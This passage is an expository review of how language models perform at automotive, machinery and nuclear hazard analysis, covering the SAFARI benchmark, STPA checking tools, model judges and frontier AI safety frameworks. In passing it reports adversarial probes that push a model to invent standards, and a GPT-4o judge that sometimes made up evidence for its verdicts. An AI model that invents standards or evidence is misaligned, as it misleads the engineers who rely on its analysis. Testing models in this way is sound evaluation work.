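A case from the SAFARI benchmark shows how much one rating can change the result. A car is slowing down at an urban junction, travelling at 40 km/h, while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses its lane 33 metres ahead. The car then malfunctions and produces unrequested drive force. The engineers rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, which add up to 8, so the event is ASIL B. A language model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which raises the total to 10 and the result to ASIL D.

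Wu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, think the model's answer mainly reflected how bad the collision would be and didn't account for the distance or the car already slowing down. That is reasonable, but the right answer also depends on the car. Suppose the unwanted force accelerates the car at 2 m/s², and the driver reacts after one second and brakes hard (at 7 m/s²). The car stops after about 24 metres. If the force accelerates the car at 3 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car needs about 37 metres and hits the person. The benchmark's inputs have no separate field for the strength of the force, but the engineers who made the original rating presumably knew what their car's motor could do.

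This makes controllability hard for outsiders to check. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes recording the evidence for each controllability rating, such as results from fault-injection tests and studies with human observers, so that a reviewer can see the basis for a rating like "C1". A language model could also use this record.

### How the SAFARI test worked

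Wu and colleagues published SAFARI in September 2026. It contains 3,000 cases from HARA workshops that certified functional safety engineers held on several industrial projects. All the cases concern unwanted drive force, but the road, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users vary. Two engineers reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

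The 90% figure is not a fair target for the models because the two engineers were reviewing existing ratings, and people are more likely to agree with a rating they are shown than to arrive at the same one themselves. Wu and colleagues did not ask engineers to rate the cases from the same inputs the models received, so nobody knows how well a competent person would do on this test.

The nine models, which included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were much newer than those in most tests of hazard analysis, although stronger models were available by December 2026. Each model had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk, and then rate the risk. Every prompt contained three similar cases with the experts' answers. Wu and colleagues tested each model in two versions, one in which it answered directly and one in which it first wrote out its reasoning, and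 ran all 18 set-ups on 1,000 of the cases.

The main score for the ratings was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (precision and recall combined) for the separate grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. If 60 of 100 events are QM, 20 are A, 15 are B and 5 are C, a program that rates every event QM is right 60% of the time. But its macro-F1 is 0.19, because its F1 is 0.75 for QM and zero for the other three grades.

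### Barely ahead of a few simple rules

For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that rates each case by a few fixed rules. For example, it gives S3 to any event involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and E4 to any urban road or motorway in good conditions. It gives C2 if the car has no driver or is too close to the other road user, and C0 otherwise.

| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Rules' macro-F1 | Model set-ups that the rules beat |
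|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The best model beat the rules on every rating, but most set-ups did worse than the rules on severity and controllability. The rules are very crude and can never produce a rating of C1 or C3, so they could not have matched the engineers' rating for the urban junction. They would probably have rated that event C0 and therefore QM.

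All of these errors come from the models' choice of the three ratings, because software converted the ratings into an ASIL for every model. The macro-F1 scores may slightly understate the models' performance. No case in the dataset has D as its correct grade, so if a model ever assigns D, the average may include it as a fifth grade with a score of zero.

The highest accuracy for ASIL was 0.533, from Qwen3.5-122B when it wrote out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues describe the grades as skewed towards QM, so most of the cases may well be QM. If more than 53.3% of the test cases are, a program that always answered QM would be more accurate than any of the models. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1, 0.261, when it answered directly, but its accuracy was only 0.415.

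### Writing out the reasoning made dangerous errors more common

Rating an event too high wastes money. If engineers rate it QM when it should have an ASIL, they may leave out safety measures that someone's life depends on. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the events that experts had graded ASIL A, B or C were rated QM when the models answered directly, and 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning first. For ASIL C events, the most serious in the dataset, the figure rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

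This is surprising because written reasoning usually helps models with multi-step problems. Wu and colleagues do not explain it. Scores for severity and controllability fell for all nine models, and a zero in either rating makes an event QM. A model that lists everything a driver could do, such as braking, steering away or switching off the motor, may then rate the event as controllable in general. Overall accuracy still rose for most of the models, as expected if they answered QM more often and most cases were QM.

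The reasoning did help with a numerical task, estimating how long the car could tolerate the fault before someone might come to harm. The average error fell for eight of the nine models, the exception being GPT-5.5.

The effect of these errors on a company depends on how it uses the grades. Under ISO 26262, engineers write a safety goal for each event that has an ASIL, such as "the car must not accelerate unless the driver asks it to". If one goal covers many events, it takes the highest grade among them. Suppose one goal covers 200 events, of which ten are ASIL C and none is D. A model could rate half of the events too low, including nine of those ten, and the goal would still be ASIL C. But if it rated a single event D by mistake, the whole goal would rise to D, which could be much more expensive to meet. Wu and colleagues scored each case separately, so their results don't show how often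 the final requirement would have been wrong.

### Are the hazards plausible?

The ratings support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models are weak at grading risk. Their other conclusion, that the models' descriptions of hazards are often plausible, depends on three scores between 0 and 1 that measure how well a model's text agrees with the experts' text.

Most models scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, which is easy because the inputs already include the kind of road user nearby and whether the car has a driver. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.626 for describing the physical consequences. The best score for the causal chain, which is how the malfunction leads to harm in that particular situation, was 0.200, equivalent to an average of 1.8 on the scorers' scale of 1 to 5. If the causal chain is that poor, "plausible" can only mean that the descriptions read well. The HAZOP worksheets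 similarly resembled the experts' text, although most of their scenarios were invalid.

But the low score may not be due entirely to the models. In one case from Wu and colleagues, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a car travelling at 20 km/h. The experts wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill road and hits the car 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and runs into the vehicle in front. Wu and colleagues criticise the model's description for leaving out the distance and the character of the road.

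The scenario included the distance, so leaving it out is a real mistake. The slope was not in the scenario as printed, and none of the eleven input fields is specifically for it. The road layout field might include it, which would be easy to check in the dataset. If it doesn't, the experts used something they knew from the original project, and a model could only have guessed it. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1 scored within 0.003 of one another on the causal chain when they answered directly. Such different models would probably score that similarly if they all lacked the same information.

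Another model scored the outputs, and certified engineers who rated 180 of them largely agreed with its scores. This suggests the scorer is reliable, but it doesn't help if the engineers were comparing the outputs with the same experts' text, including the slope.

The scores for safety goals have a similar problem. The best was 0.557, lower than expected given that every case has the same malfunction and could have nearly the same goal. Across the set-ups, this score rises and falls almost exactly with ASIL accuracy. This is probably because a QM event needs no safety goal, so a model that gets the grade wrong writes a goal where the experts have none, or omits one where they have one. If so, the score mostly measures grading accuracy again and is a poor measure of how well models write safety goals.

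### Drafting events and safety goals

Engineers who use the drafts would provide better evidence of their quality. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tried to automate as much of HARA as possible for self-driving cars, because repeating the analysis after every software update slows development. They found that expert review was still crucial to ensure valid results.

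*AI-enabled DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, 2025) describes a chain of prompts that starts from the item definition, a short document on what a function does and how it interacts with the driver and surroundings. One prompt derives malfunctions from this document and another derives driving scenarios, with help from the company's catalogues of both. The program then pairs every malfunction with every scenario. Further prompts turn the pairs into hazardous events, rate their severity and write safety goals. Like the STPA grid, the pairing cannot supply a scenario missing from the lists.

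The chain has a prompt for severity but none for exposure or controllability. This may matter less in a self-driving car than elsewhere, because engineers would often have to assume that nobody is ready to take over. But the chain also omits the rating on which the SAFARI models did worst.

In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri and colleagues describe how experts from several companies evaluated each version of the prototype with comments and scores. A team at one company then tried it and assessed its efficiency. The prototype also checks for requirements that repeat or contradict one another, a task that grows quickly with the number of events.

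*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared models' hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. It concluded that models are promising for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not as a replacement for the engineers. This fits the SAFARI results, since none of those three jobs requires the model to decide how dangerous something is.

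### Performance levels for machines

Makers of industrial machinery do a simpler version of the same task. Under ISO 13849, they assign each safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard, a required performance level from a to e. The engineer sets the level by making three binary choices: whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm.

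A slight injury, rare exposure and a fair chance of avoiding the harm give level a. Frequent exposure and almost no chance of avoidance each raise the level by one step, and a serious injury raises it by two. An operator who reaches into a printing press every ten minutes and could lose a finger faces a serious injury and frequent exposure, so the level is d if the operator could pull back in time and e if not. As with cars, judging whether someone could get out of the way takes the most knowledge of the actual situation.

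In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) had ChatGPT analyse the risks of motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses. An expert gave feedback on each answer, and ChatGPT tried again. In all four cases, its final answers agreed completely with the existing reference analyses. It also suggested scenarios that enriched the analysis. The process received an average rating of 4.95 out of 5 for saving time.

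Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its questioner for signs of when to stop tapping its hoof. Iyenghar uses the name to warn that a model can give correct-looking answers without solving the problem, which is why the expert is there. The warning applies to this test as well. If an expert corrects a model until its answer is right, we should expect complete agreement, and it shows mainly that the expert knew the answer and that ChatGPT changed its answers when corrected. The score for saving time was a rating on a scale, not a comparison of hours.

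In a second test, from May 2025, Iyenghar asked a model for hazard classifications and required performance levels in four ways, without a human expert. Answers to a plain request were 24.2% accurate, and telling the model to act as a particular kind of expert raised this only to 25.8%. Picking one of the five performance levels at random would be right about 20% of the time. When the prompt included relevant material that a program had retrieved, accuracy rose to 75.8%, and adding the expert role made no further difference.

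The model's general knowledge was therefore almost useless for this task, and the right reference material tripled its accuracy. The SAFARI models also had retrieved examples in every prompt, but the best model was right only 53.3% of the time. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a machinery rating requires three choices with two options each, whereas HARA has four or five options for each rating. Even at 75.8%, about a quarter of the answers are wrong, and an engineer who doesn't know which ones has to check them all.

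### A model that knew the plant better than the method

A car's controllability rating requires judging what a driver would do. Nuclear engineers make such judgements using human reliability analysis, which identifies the actions people must take in an accident and estimates how likely they are to fail. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested Claude Opus 4.1 on IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

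The accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the reactor leak into the steam circuit. Hildebrandt and Arigi gave the model no information about any particular plant. The model wrote a simple version of the accident and one with several other failures, including a valve stuck open and a loss of outside power. It then analysed how the operators might fail in each, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

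The accidents were technically coherent. The model described the emergency procedures correctly, gave realistic control room signals, and identified the critical actions operators must take, such as isolating the damaged steam generator. Its main weakness here was that it may have combined details from different plants. For example, two of the pressure settings it gave may not belong to the same design.

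The analysis was much worse. The model listed six possible human failures without first writing the narrative, timeline and task analysis that the method requires. It counted failing to cool the reactor and failing to lower its pressure as separate failures, although analysts normally treat them as one because operators alternate between the two tasks and each affects the other. It also borrowed the term "teamwork" from other methods, and described some conditions as having a positive effect on the operators, although IDHEAS-ECA allows only no effect or a negative one. Finally, it named "dominant failure modes" without calculating any probabilities, so it had no basis for calling them dominant.

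Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that the analysis would be unsuitable for safety-critical use. They tested one analysis by one model, dating from August 2025, and no human analyst did the same task for comparison. Still, the analysis showed extensive knowledge of how a nuclear plant runs but was careless in its method, which is the reverse of what one might expect from a machine. An organisation that used the model to relieve its domain experts would have needed more time from its method experts.

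Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. A program can reject a term that isn't on the method's list, or block the next step until the timeline exists. Hildebrandt and Arigi suggest connecting the model to a structured database of the method's steps and vocabulary, which would have much the same effect. The mistake about cooling and pressure would be harder to catch, because both entries use acceptable terms and describe things that operators really do. The expert who objected to them had to know how operators bring a reactor down.

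## Checking machine-drafted analyses and deciding whether to accept them

An organisation deciding whether to rely on a hazard analysis drafted by a language model can use software to find some kinds of error with little effort, but people have to look for the rest. Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that Tetteh and colleagues described in July 2026, is one of the most thorough attempts to automate the checking.

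### How the tool drafts and checks an analysis

The user describes the system in a short file and lists candidate control actions. The tool then works through five stages:

1. The model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure freely.
2. Ordinary software makes the model fill every cell of the step 3 table, and the model then writes a safety constraint for each unsafe control action.
3. Eight automatic checks search the result for faults.
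4. If the user has chosen several models, the software compares their analyses.
5. If the checks have found an error, the software refuses to produce a PDF or email the report. The engineer can still read the draft, and can override the block by giving a written reason, which the tool saves.

The paper's two lists of the eight checks differ slightly. Together they cover unfilled cells, missing links, vague wording, overconfident claims, standards not on a reference list, and items with no stated level of confidence. One check is for the passive voice, because "the doors should be closed" doesn't identify who has to close them.

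The tool also logs the time, model name and settings for every call to a model. By default it stores only a hash of each prompt and answer, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor who has a copy of the text can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine, but can't recover the text from the hash. A company that may need the exact prompts years later should turn on full logging.

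Tetteh and colleagues developed several of these features by applying STPA to the tool itself, counting the model, the checks and the engineer among the controllers. One unsafe control action they identified was emailing a report that still contained errors, which led them to block exporting in such cases. The analysis also produced eight principles for running such a tool. These and 21 principles for writing analyses form the "constitution" in the tool's name, a list of rules that the software puts into the model's instructions.

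Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, also used STPA to examine the use of language models in safety work. They identified risks in the model's behaviour and in how engineers interact with it. They proposed validation and training for engineers, and said further research has to establish whether these measures work.

The 21 writing principles change what a model writes. Tetteh and colleagues tested them with 20 adversarial probes, requests designed to provoke a bad answer, such as one that invents a standard or skips a type of unsafe control action. They scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The average score was 1.03 with no principles and 1.85 with the 21, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles for a helpful, honest assistant raised the average only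 to 1.05.

This is a large improvement, but the same team wrote the principles, the probes and the scoring rubric, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers independently. The result shows that a model invents fewer standards when its instructions forbid doing so, but not that it finds more hazards.

### Which errors the checks can find

The checks look at wording and structure, so they can find an error only if it leaves a trace in one or the other. In an analysis of the train doors, they would do roughly as follows:

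| Error | Example | Would the checks find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | An unsafe control action that names no hazard | Yes |
| Vague constraint | "The doors must close at an adequate speed" | Yes |
| Overconfident claim | "This analysis is complete" | Yes |
| Invented standard | A standard number that does not exist | Yes, if the reference list is good |
| Wrong "not applicable" | "Withholding 'open doors' is never hazardous, because closed doors protect passengers" | No |
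| False causal claim | "Cutting power to the door sensor makes the doors open" (when they would close) | No |
| Absent controller or hazard | Nobody listed the maintenance technician | No |

An automated check can lead a model to replace a vague constraint with a precise but unsupported one. Suppose the software rejects "the controller must stop the doors promptly if they touch someone", and the model changes "promptly" to "within 200 milliseconds". The new constraint passes because an engineer can test it. But unless somebody has worked out how hard the doors press in that time, the figure may be a guess, and it is no longer clear from the wording that someone still has to choose a number.

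Citations have a similar problem. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, 118 of the 156 constraints in its analysis cited an external standard or document. A program can confirm that a cited source exists, but somebody has to read it to check whether it supports the constraint.

In the same analysis, the model filled all 156 cells with an unsafe control action and marked none as not applicable. Tetteh and colleagues count this as full coverage, but the model may have filled some cells that should have been marked not applicable. At four cells for each control action, the analysis had 39 control actions. One of the four cells is for a command that stops too soon or lasts too long, which makes sense only for commands that last for some time, unlike the water heater's "heater on" and "heater off". It would be surprising if all 39 commands of a software tool could last too long.

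The checks are also a poor measure of how thorough an analysis is. GPT-4o's tables had an average of 45 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4's had 183, but the tables were equally full, so a check for blank cells would pass either.

### When two models agree

Comparing analyses from different models might reveal what a single model has missed, but the software has to recognise when two differently worded items mean the same thing. An early version of the tool compared the items' identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names.

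The current version removes common words such as "is" and "while", then divides the number of words that two items share by the number of different words in both. It counts the items as a match if the result is above 0.4. Take these two hazards:

- Doors open while train is moving
- Train leaves station with doors open

The first is reduced to the words "doors", "open", "train" and "moving", and the second to "train", "leaves", "station", "doors" and "open". They share three of the six distinct words, so the score is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and the software correctly matches them.

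But "doors open while train is stopped" scores higher against the first hazard, at 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, although it describes an ordinary station stop. And "carriage exits unlock before vehicle halts" describes nearly the same danger as the first hazard but scores zero.

Tetteh and colleagues used software that compares meanings instead of words to measure how many matches the method misses. It found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Some of these may be wrong, since such software can also treat opposites as matches. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between models is probably a difference in wording.

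The tool calculates agreement by dividing the number of matches by the length of the longer list. If one model lists 45 unsafe control actions and another lists 183, agreement can't exceed 25%, even if the longer list contains every item on the shorter one. An engineer would need to see which items differ to interpret such a figure.

High agreement between models can also mislead, because they can miss the same things. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including the same STPA examples. If that text rarely mentions depot technicians who switch off door sensors, several models may leave the technician out of their analyses.

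Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a formula for how much this could matter. Several people and a language model analyse a system separately, and someone then combines their findings. The expected share of safety issues that at least one of them finds is

1 − *ρs* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)^*k*(1 − *a*)

Here *k* is the number of people, *h* is the share of issues each person finds, and *a* is the share the model finds. In the formula, the analysts tend to fail together on a fraction *ρ* of the issues, and *s* is the chance that they all miss such an issue.

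In Siddique's example, three people each find 85% of the issues and the model finds 65%. If their misses were independent, the four together would miss only about 0.1% (0.15³ × 0.35). With *ρ* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4, they miss about 12%. Nearly all of that comes from the shared blind spot, so adding a hundred more analysts of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in real hazard analyses. But Chen and Fleming's test with patents gives some evidence that the misses overlap, at least when the same models answer repeatedly.

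Disagreement between models is more useful to an engineer than agreement. If one model lists a technician and another doesn't, the engineer can check whether the technician exists, but if both omit the technician, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Models as judges

A language model can also judge whether each entry is correct. This could catch some errors that a word search can't, such as a false claim about what happens when the door sensor loses power.

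Tetteh and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how many of their principles several analyses reflected, and compared its verdicts with those of a keyword-search program. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.39. In the analyses written without any principles, GPT-4o found all 21 writing principles and the keyword program found 13. In those written with the general list, GPT-4o found five and the keyword program found 12. GPT-4o also sometimes made up evidence for its verdicts.

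No experts scored the same analyses, so either method could be wrong in a particular case. But the keyword count hardly changed while the judge's count fell from 21 to five, which makes the judge hard to trust. GPT-4o was more than two years old by then, and a newer model would probably do better.

Models used as judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested models that compare the safety of other models' answers. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero, so each model should always have chosen the most likely next word. Some judges still changed their verdicts between identical runs. The changes could be larger than the gaps that often separate models in published rankings. Larger judges were not clearly more consistent than smaller ones.

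The researchers recommend running such judges several times and averaging the results. This reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

Certified engineers largely agreed with the scores from the judge that Wu and colleagues used for SAFARI, but that judge could compare each output with an expert's answer. A new design has no expert answer yet, so a judge would have to determine whether a causal claim is true without one, which is harder.

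### Running the same analysis again

Tetteh and colleagues found how misleading a single run can be. In an early, exploratory test, their tool analysed its own design under different sets of instructions and seemed to identify all eight principles for running such a tool only when it had the full constitution. They then repeated the test with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. This time GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together identified six of the eight principles with no constitution and only three with the full one.

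Even that difference was mostly noise. Over three runs with different seeds, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0, and the first varied a lot between runs. Tetteh and colleagues withdrew their original interpretation and reported the failed replication.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reliability, both taken from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is whether the same prompt gives the same result each time, and parallel-forms reliability is whether prompts that differ only in irrelevant details give the same result.

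Tetteh and colleagues tested the first of these by having four models each analyse a car's automatic emergency braking three times, with a different seed each time:

| Model | Unsafe control actions (average ± standard deviation) | Agreement on principles (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 112 ± 0 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 ± 4.6 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 ± 6.1 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 152 ± 4.0 | 0.62 |

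The last column shows whether the same principles appeared in the wording of every run. Claude Sonnet 4's total varied by less than 3%, but it had the lowest agreement on principles, so the content can change between runs even when the total is steady. Results also depended on the system being analyzed. DeepSeek-V3's total varied by about 10% for the brakes and 24% for a drone's automatic landing system.

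Parallel-forms reliability looks worse, since the team's three descriptions of the same system led to results ranging from 48 to 80 cells. But the longer descriptions contained more detail, so the three were not strictly equivalent.

A model's performance can also vary within one analysis. Siddique cites *From hallucinations to hazards*, a Safety Science paper by Bharadwaj and colleagues that benchmarked models for hazard analysis and found significant variability across categories of hazard. An engineer who finds one part of a draft reliable therefore can't assume the same of parts that cover other kinds of hazard.

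Repeating an analysis helps only with errors that vary between runs. If a model leaves out the maintenance technician in all ten runs, comparing them will not reveal the omission. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites studies in medicine, education and professional testing that found consistency only weakly related to correctness.

### Reviewing before the draft is finished

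Fraunhofer IKS's three-phase tool, AS-PHALT, prompts the engineer to check the work before the model generates any hazards.

In the first phase, the engineer writes a short description, and the tool derives requirements from it, such as "the robot must slow down when the worker reaches across the bench". Before going on, the engineer corrects these requirements and can add any missing details, such as a cleaner who works around the robot at night.

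In the second phase, the tool proposes hazards based on the approved requirements and the hazard categories in the relevant standards. It presents them in a fixed format so the engineer can quickly remove duplicates and irrelevant entries and refine the rest. In the third phase, the tool makes a first estimate of how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, how likely the event is and whether someone could avoid it. It uses these estimates to calculate a Safety Integrity Level, a grade that plays much the same role for machinery as an ASIL does for cars.

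The early review makes sense because a mistake in the description affects everything that follows, and a page of requirements is quicker to read than a long table of hazards, but the tool can't make the engineer think of the cleaner. The third phase also needs careful review because it involves the kind of rating that models did badly in the SAFARI test.

Fraunhofer IKS's manufacturing case study, in which experts alone still made the more complete list, fits this assessment. The institute lists several open questions, including how to measure confidence in such tools and how to qualify and certify them.

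### What NASA's reviewers looked for

Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, asked whether there was any scientific evidence that language models are fit for a closely related job, producing or assessing the arguments in a safety case. Their survey, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works, including four preprints, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed that a model write all or part of an argument, six that it look for "defeaters" (reasons an argument might be wrong), and four that it translate parts of the argument into a formal language for further analysis.

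Only eight of the 14 described a test of how well the idea worked, and Graydon and Lehman found weaknesses in every kind of test:

- **Quizzes** asked the model about notation, such as how many kinds of element a safety argument diagram can contain. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them doesn't show that a model can write a sound argument.
- **Replication tests** measured whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors decided that it had completely identified more than half.
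- **Comparisons** scored several models or prompts against a human-made example. They can show which does best, but the best may still not be good enough.

The replication tests used examples published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been reproducing their training data. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what aviation standards require. In some studies, researchers criticized a model for not producing the "right number" of defeaters, although nobody knows what that number is. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field.

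Their review was not about hazard analysis, but the two tasks overlap, since some of the published defeaters were failure conditions, such as a loss of power, that a hazard analysis should already have listed. Tests of hazard analysis share some of the same weaknesses. For instance, Raeisdanaei and colleagues took their systems from a handbook that GPT-4o may have seen in training.

Graydon and Lehman also doubt that models will save much money, which was a motive in six of the 14 works. Safety arguments are expensive because they require gathering data and thinking, and a model mainly saves typing. Supervising a model is also a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They may be tempted to take short cuts, which could make the system less safe. If a model helps because it has absorbed common patterns of argument, a printed checklist of those patterns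 might help just as much.

They call these uses "experimental" because the studies had not shown that they work, and there were good reasons to think they might reduce safety or fail to cut costs. They list 14 questions for researchers, including whether people will still notice evidence against a claim and how the total cost of certification will change.

### Could newer models change the verdict?

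One objection is that this evidence is old. Hunter, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested CoDefeater, their tool for finding defeaters, with GPT-3.5. Graydon and Lehman illustrate models' unreliability with a Google search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably stands for programmable electronic systems. Google's AI summary confused PES with PPE and gave advice about masks and gloves. A model from late 2026 would be much less likely to make that mistake.

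Structured workflows address another part of the criticism. They record how each entry follows from earlier ones, and their automatic checks do much of the clerical work, so reviewers can spend more time on the content.

Tetteh and colleagues provide some evidence for both points. When their tool analysed itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together reflected 12 of the 21 principles for writing and three of the eight for running the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together reflected 18 of the 21 and all eight. However, both pairs had the full list of principles in their instructions, and some of the eight describe an unsafe control action that the model should write. The result shows that newer models follow long instructions better, which is useful, but it isn't strong evidence that they discover more on their own.

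Researchers will still need better tests as models improve. Newer models have probably been trained on more published hazard analyses, so fair tests need to use unpublished systems. Researchers also need to compare the results with those of experts who work without a model. More than a year after the NASA review, Tetteh and colleagues had no comparison with human experts, which they called the most important validation still missing.

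Supervision may even become harder as drafts improve. If one entry in five is wrong, a table of 120 entries contains about 24 errors, and a reviewer soon learns to be suspicious. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer still has to read all 120 entries to find about one error. The second draft is better, but testing the model on its own can't show whether the finished analysis will be better than one made by experts alone, because that depends on what the reviewer does with the draft.

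### What the standards require

Separate industry standards cover the analysis and the tool that helps produce it. SAE J3307, published in March 2025, covers the analysis. According to Thomas and Young, SAE developed it because government bodies and large companies had begun to require STPA, including from their suppliers. It defines the steps, tasks and deliverables an analysis needs to count as STPA, so a customer can refer to it in a contract.

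A language model could produce a document for each deliverable in an afternoon, so an auditor who only counted documents would learn little. When Thomas and Young audited a project against the standard, they also interviewed the people who did the work.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers the software tools that engineers use to develop cars. A company has to consider whether an error in a tool could introduce a fault into the car or prevent people from finding one, and how likely someone is to notice the error. If an error could do either, the company has to qualify the tool, for example by testing it against its specification, unless someone would almost certainly notice the error.

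These rules suit a tool such as a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a program and should give the same result every time, but they are harder to apply to a language model. A company that argued the model needs no qualification because experts will review every entry would be assuming that those experts are good at finding errors, which Graydon and Lehman say nobody has established.

The company could test the assumption by taking a finished analysis, making 20 of its entries wrong, deleting ten of its hazards, and giving it to reviewers who don't know what has changed. If they found 18 of the wrong entries but only two of the missing hazards, the company would have some reason to rely on them to correct a model's entries, but not to notice hazards the model had left out.

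Siddique argues that the rules have a gap because they treat a tool's output as correct or incorrect and focus on whether people can catch the errors. Siddique makes the same criticism of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a draft international specification for AI tools. Under these definitions, a model has not malfunctioned if it writes a plausible list of hazards in which every item is right but several hazards are missing.

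Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, offer a more flexible approach. (This is C. Thomas, not the John Thomas who helped develop STPA.) They classify uses of language models in safety engineering by how independently the model acts, how much its work affects the product, and how easily people can observe its output. People can easily see the entries in a drafted table of unsafe control actions, but not which entries are missing. Thomas and Wagner also warn engineers against both rejecting a useful tool and relying on it too much.

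The manufacturer remains accountable for the product's safety, whatever tool drafted the analysis. For projects where failure would have serious consequences, Thomas and Young recommend a formal sign-off by a lead STPA engineer. The signature means little if that engineer only skimmed the draft, and an outside assessor can't tell from the document whether that happened. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even if experts reasoned through one and merely accepted the other from a model. A log of calls to the model would show where the entries came from, but not how carefully anyone considered them. The assessor could find out more by choosing a few entries, including some marked "not applicable", and asking the engineer who signed to explain them.

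## Analysing the hazards of AI systems

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks explaining what they will do if a model becomes able to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold the companies to account. It therefore matters how a company decides which harms to include.

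Mylius looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI identified hazards in the frameworks they had published by early 2025. The companies mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. Experts at a workshop may well think of the worst hazards, but nobody can tell from their list what they didn't discuss. Mylius argues that a safety case based on such a list can't give high assurance that it covers every significant risk. SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, had made much the same criticism in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.

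### The frameworks of 2026

Companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for gaps in it. Each report must list the threat models (specific ways an AI model could cause harm) and give the criteria for choosing them, so outsiders can ask why a particular threat is missing. But Anthropic does not name a procedure for finding threats. In its first report under the new rules, it concentrated on a few "particularly salient" catastrophic risks.

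In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The company says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and develop scenarios. The part on identifying risks lists who the company consults, such as academics, industry bodies and governments, but does not name any of the processes.

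Google DeepMind (2025) said in September 2025 that its assessments include "systematic risk identification", and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has a section on the subject. Mylius was looking for the word "systematic", but outsiders also need to know which method a company used before they can check whether the company followed it properly.

Mylius's description therefore still fits Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well, although both now explain more of what they do. They may use a systematic method without publishing it, so Mylius recommends that companies name their method in their frameworks.

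Other reviews have found similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that companies still lacked transparent threat modelling. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) credits the companies' frameworks with being agile and specific to the newest systems, but objects that companies often don't state how they define risk, or how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm. These gaps are partly excusable because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most standards for AI risk date from before today's general-purpose systems, and the science has changed too quickly for a stable consensus to form.

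### An AI agent inside a company

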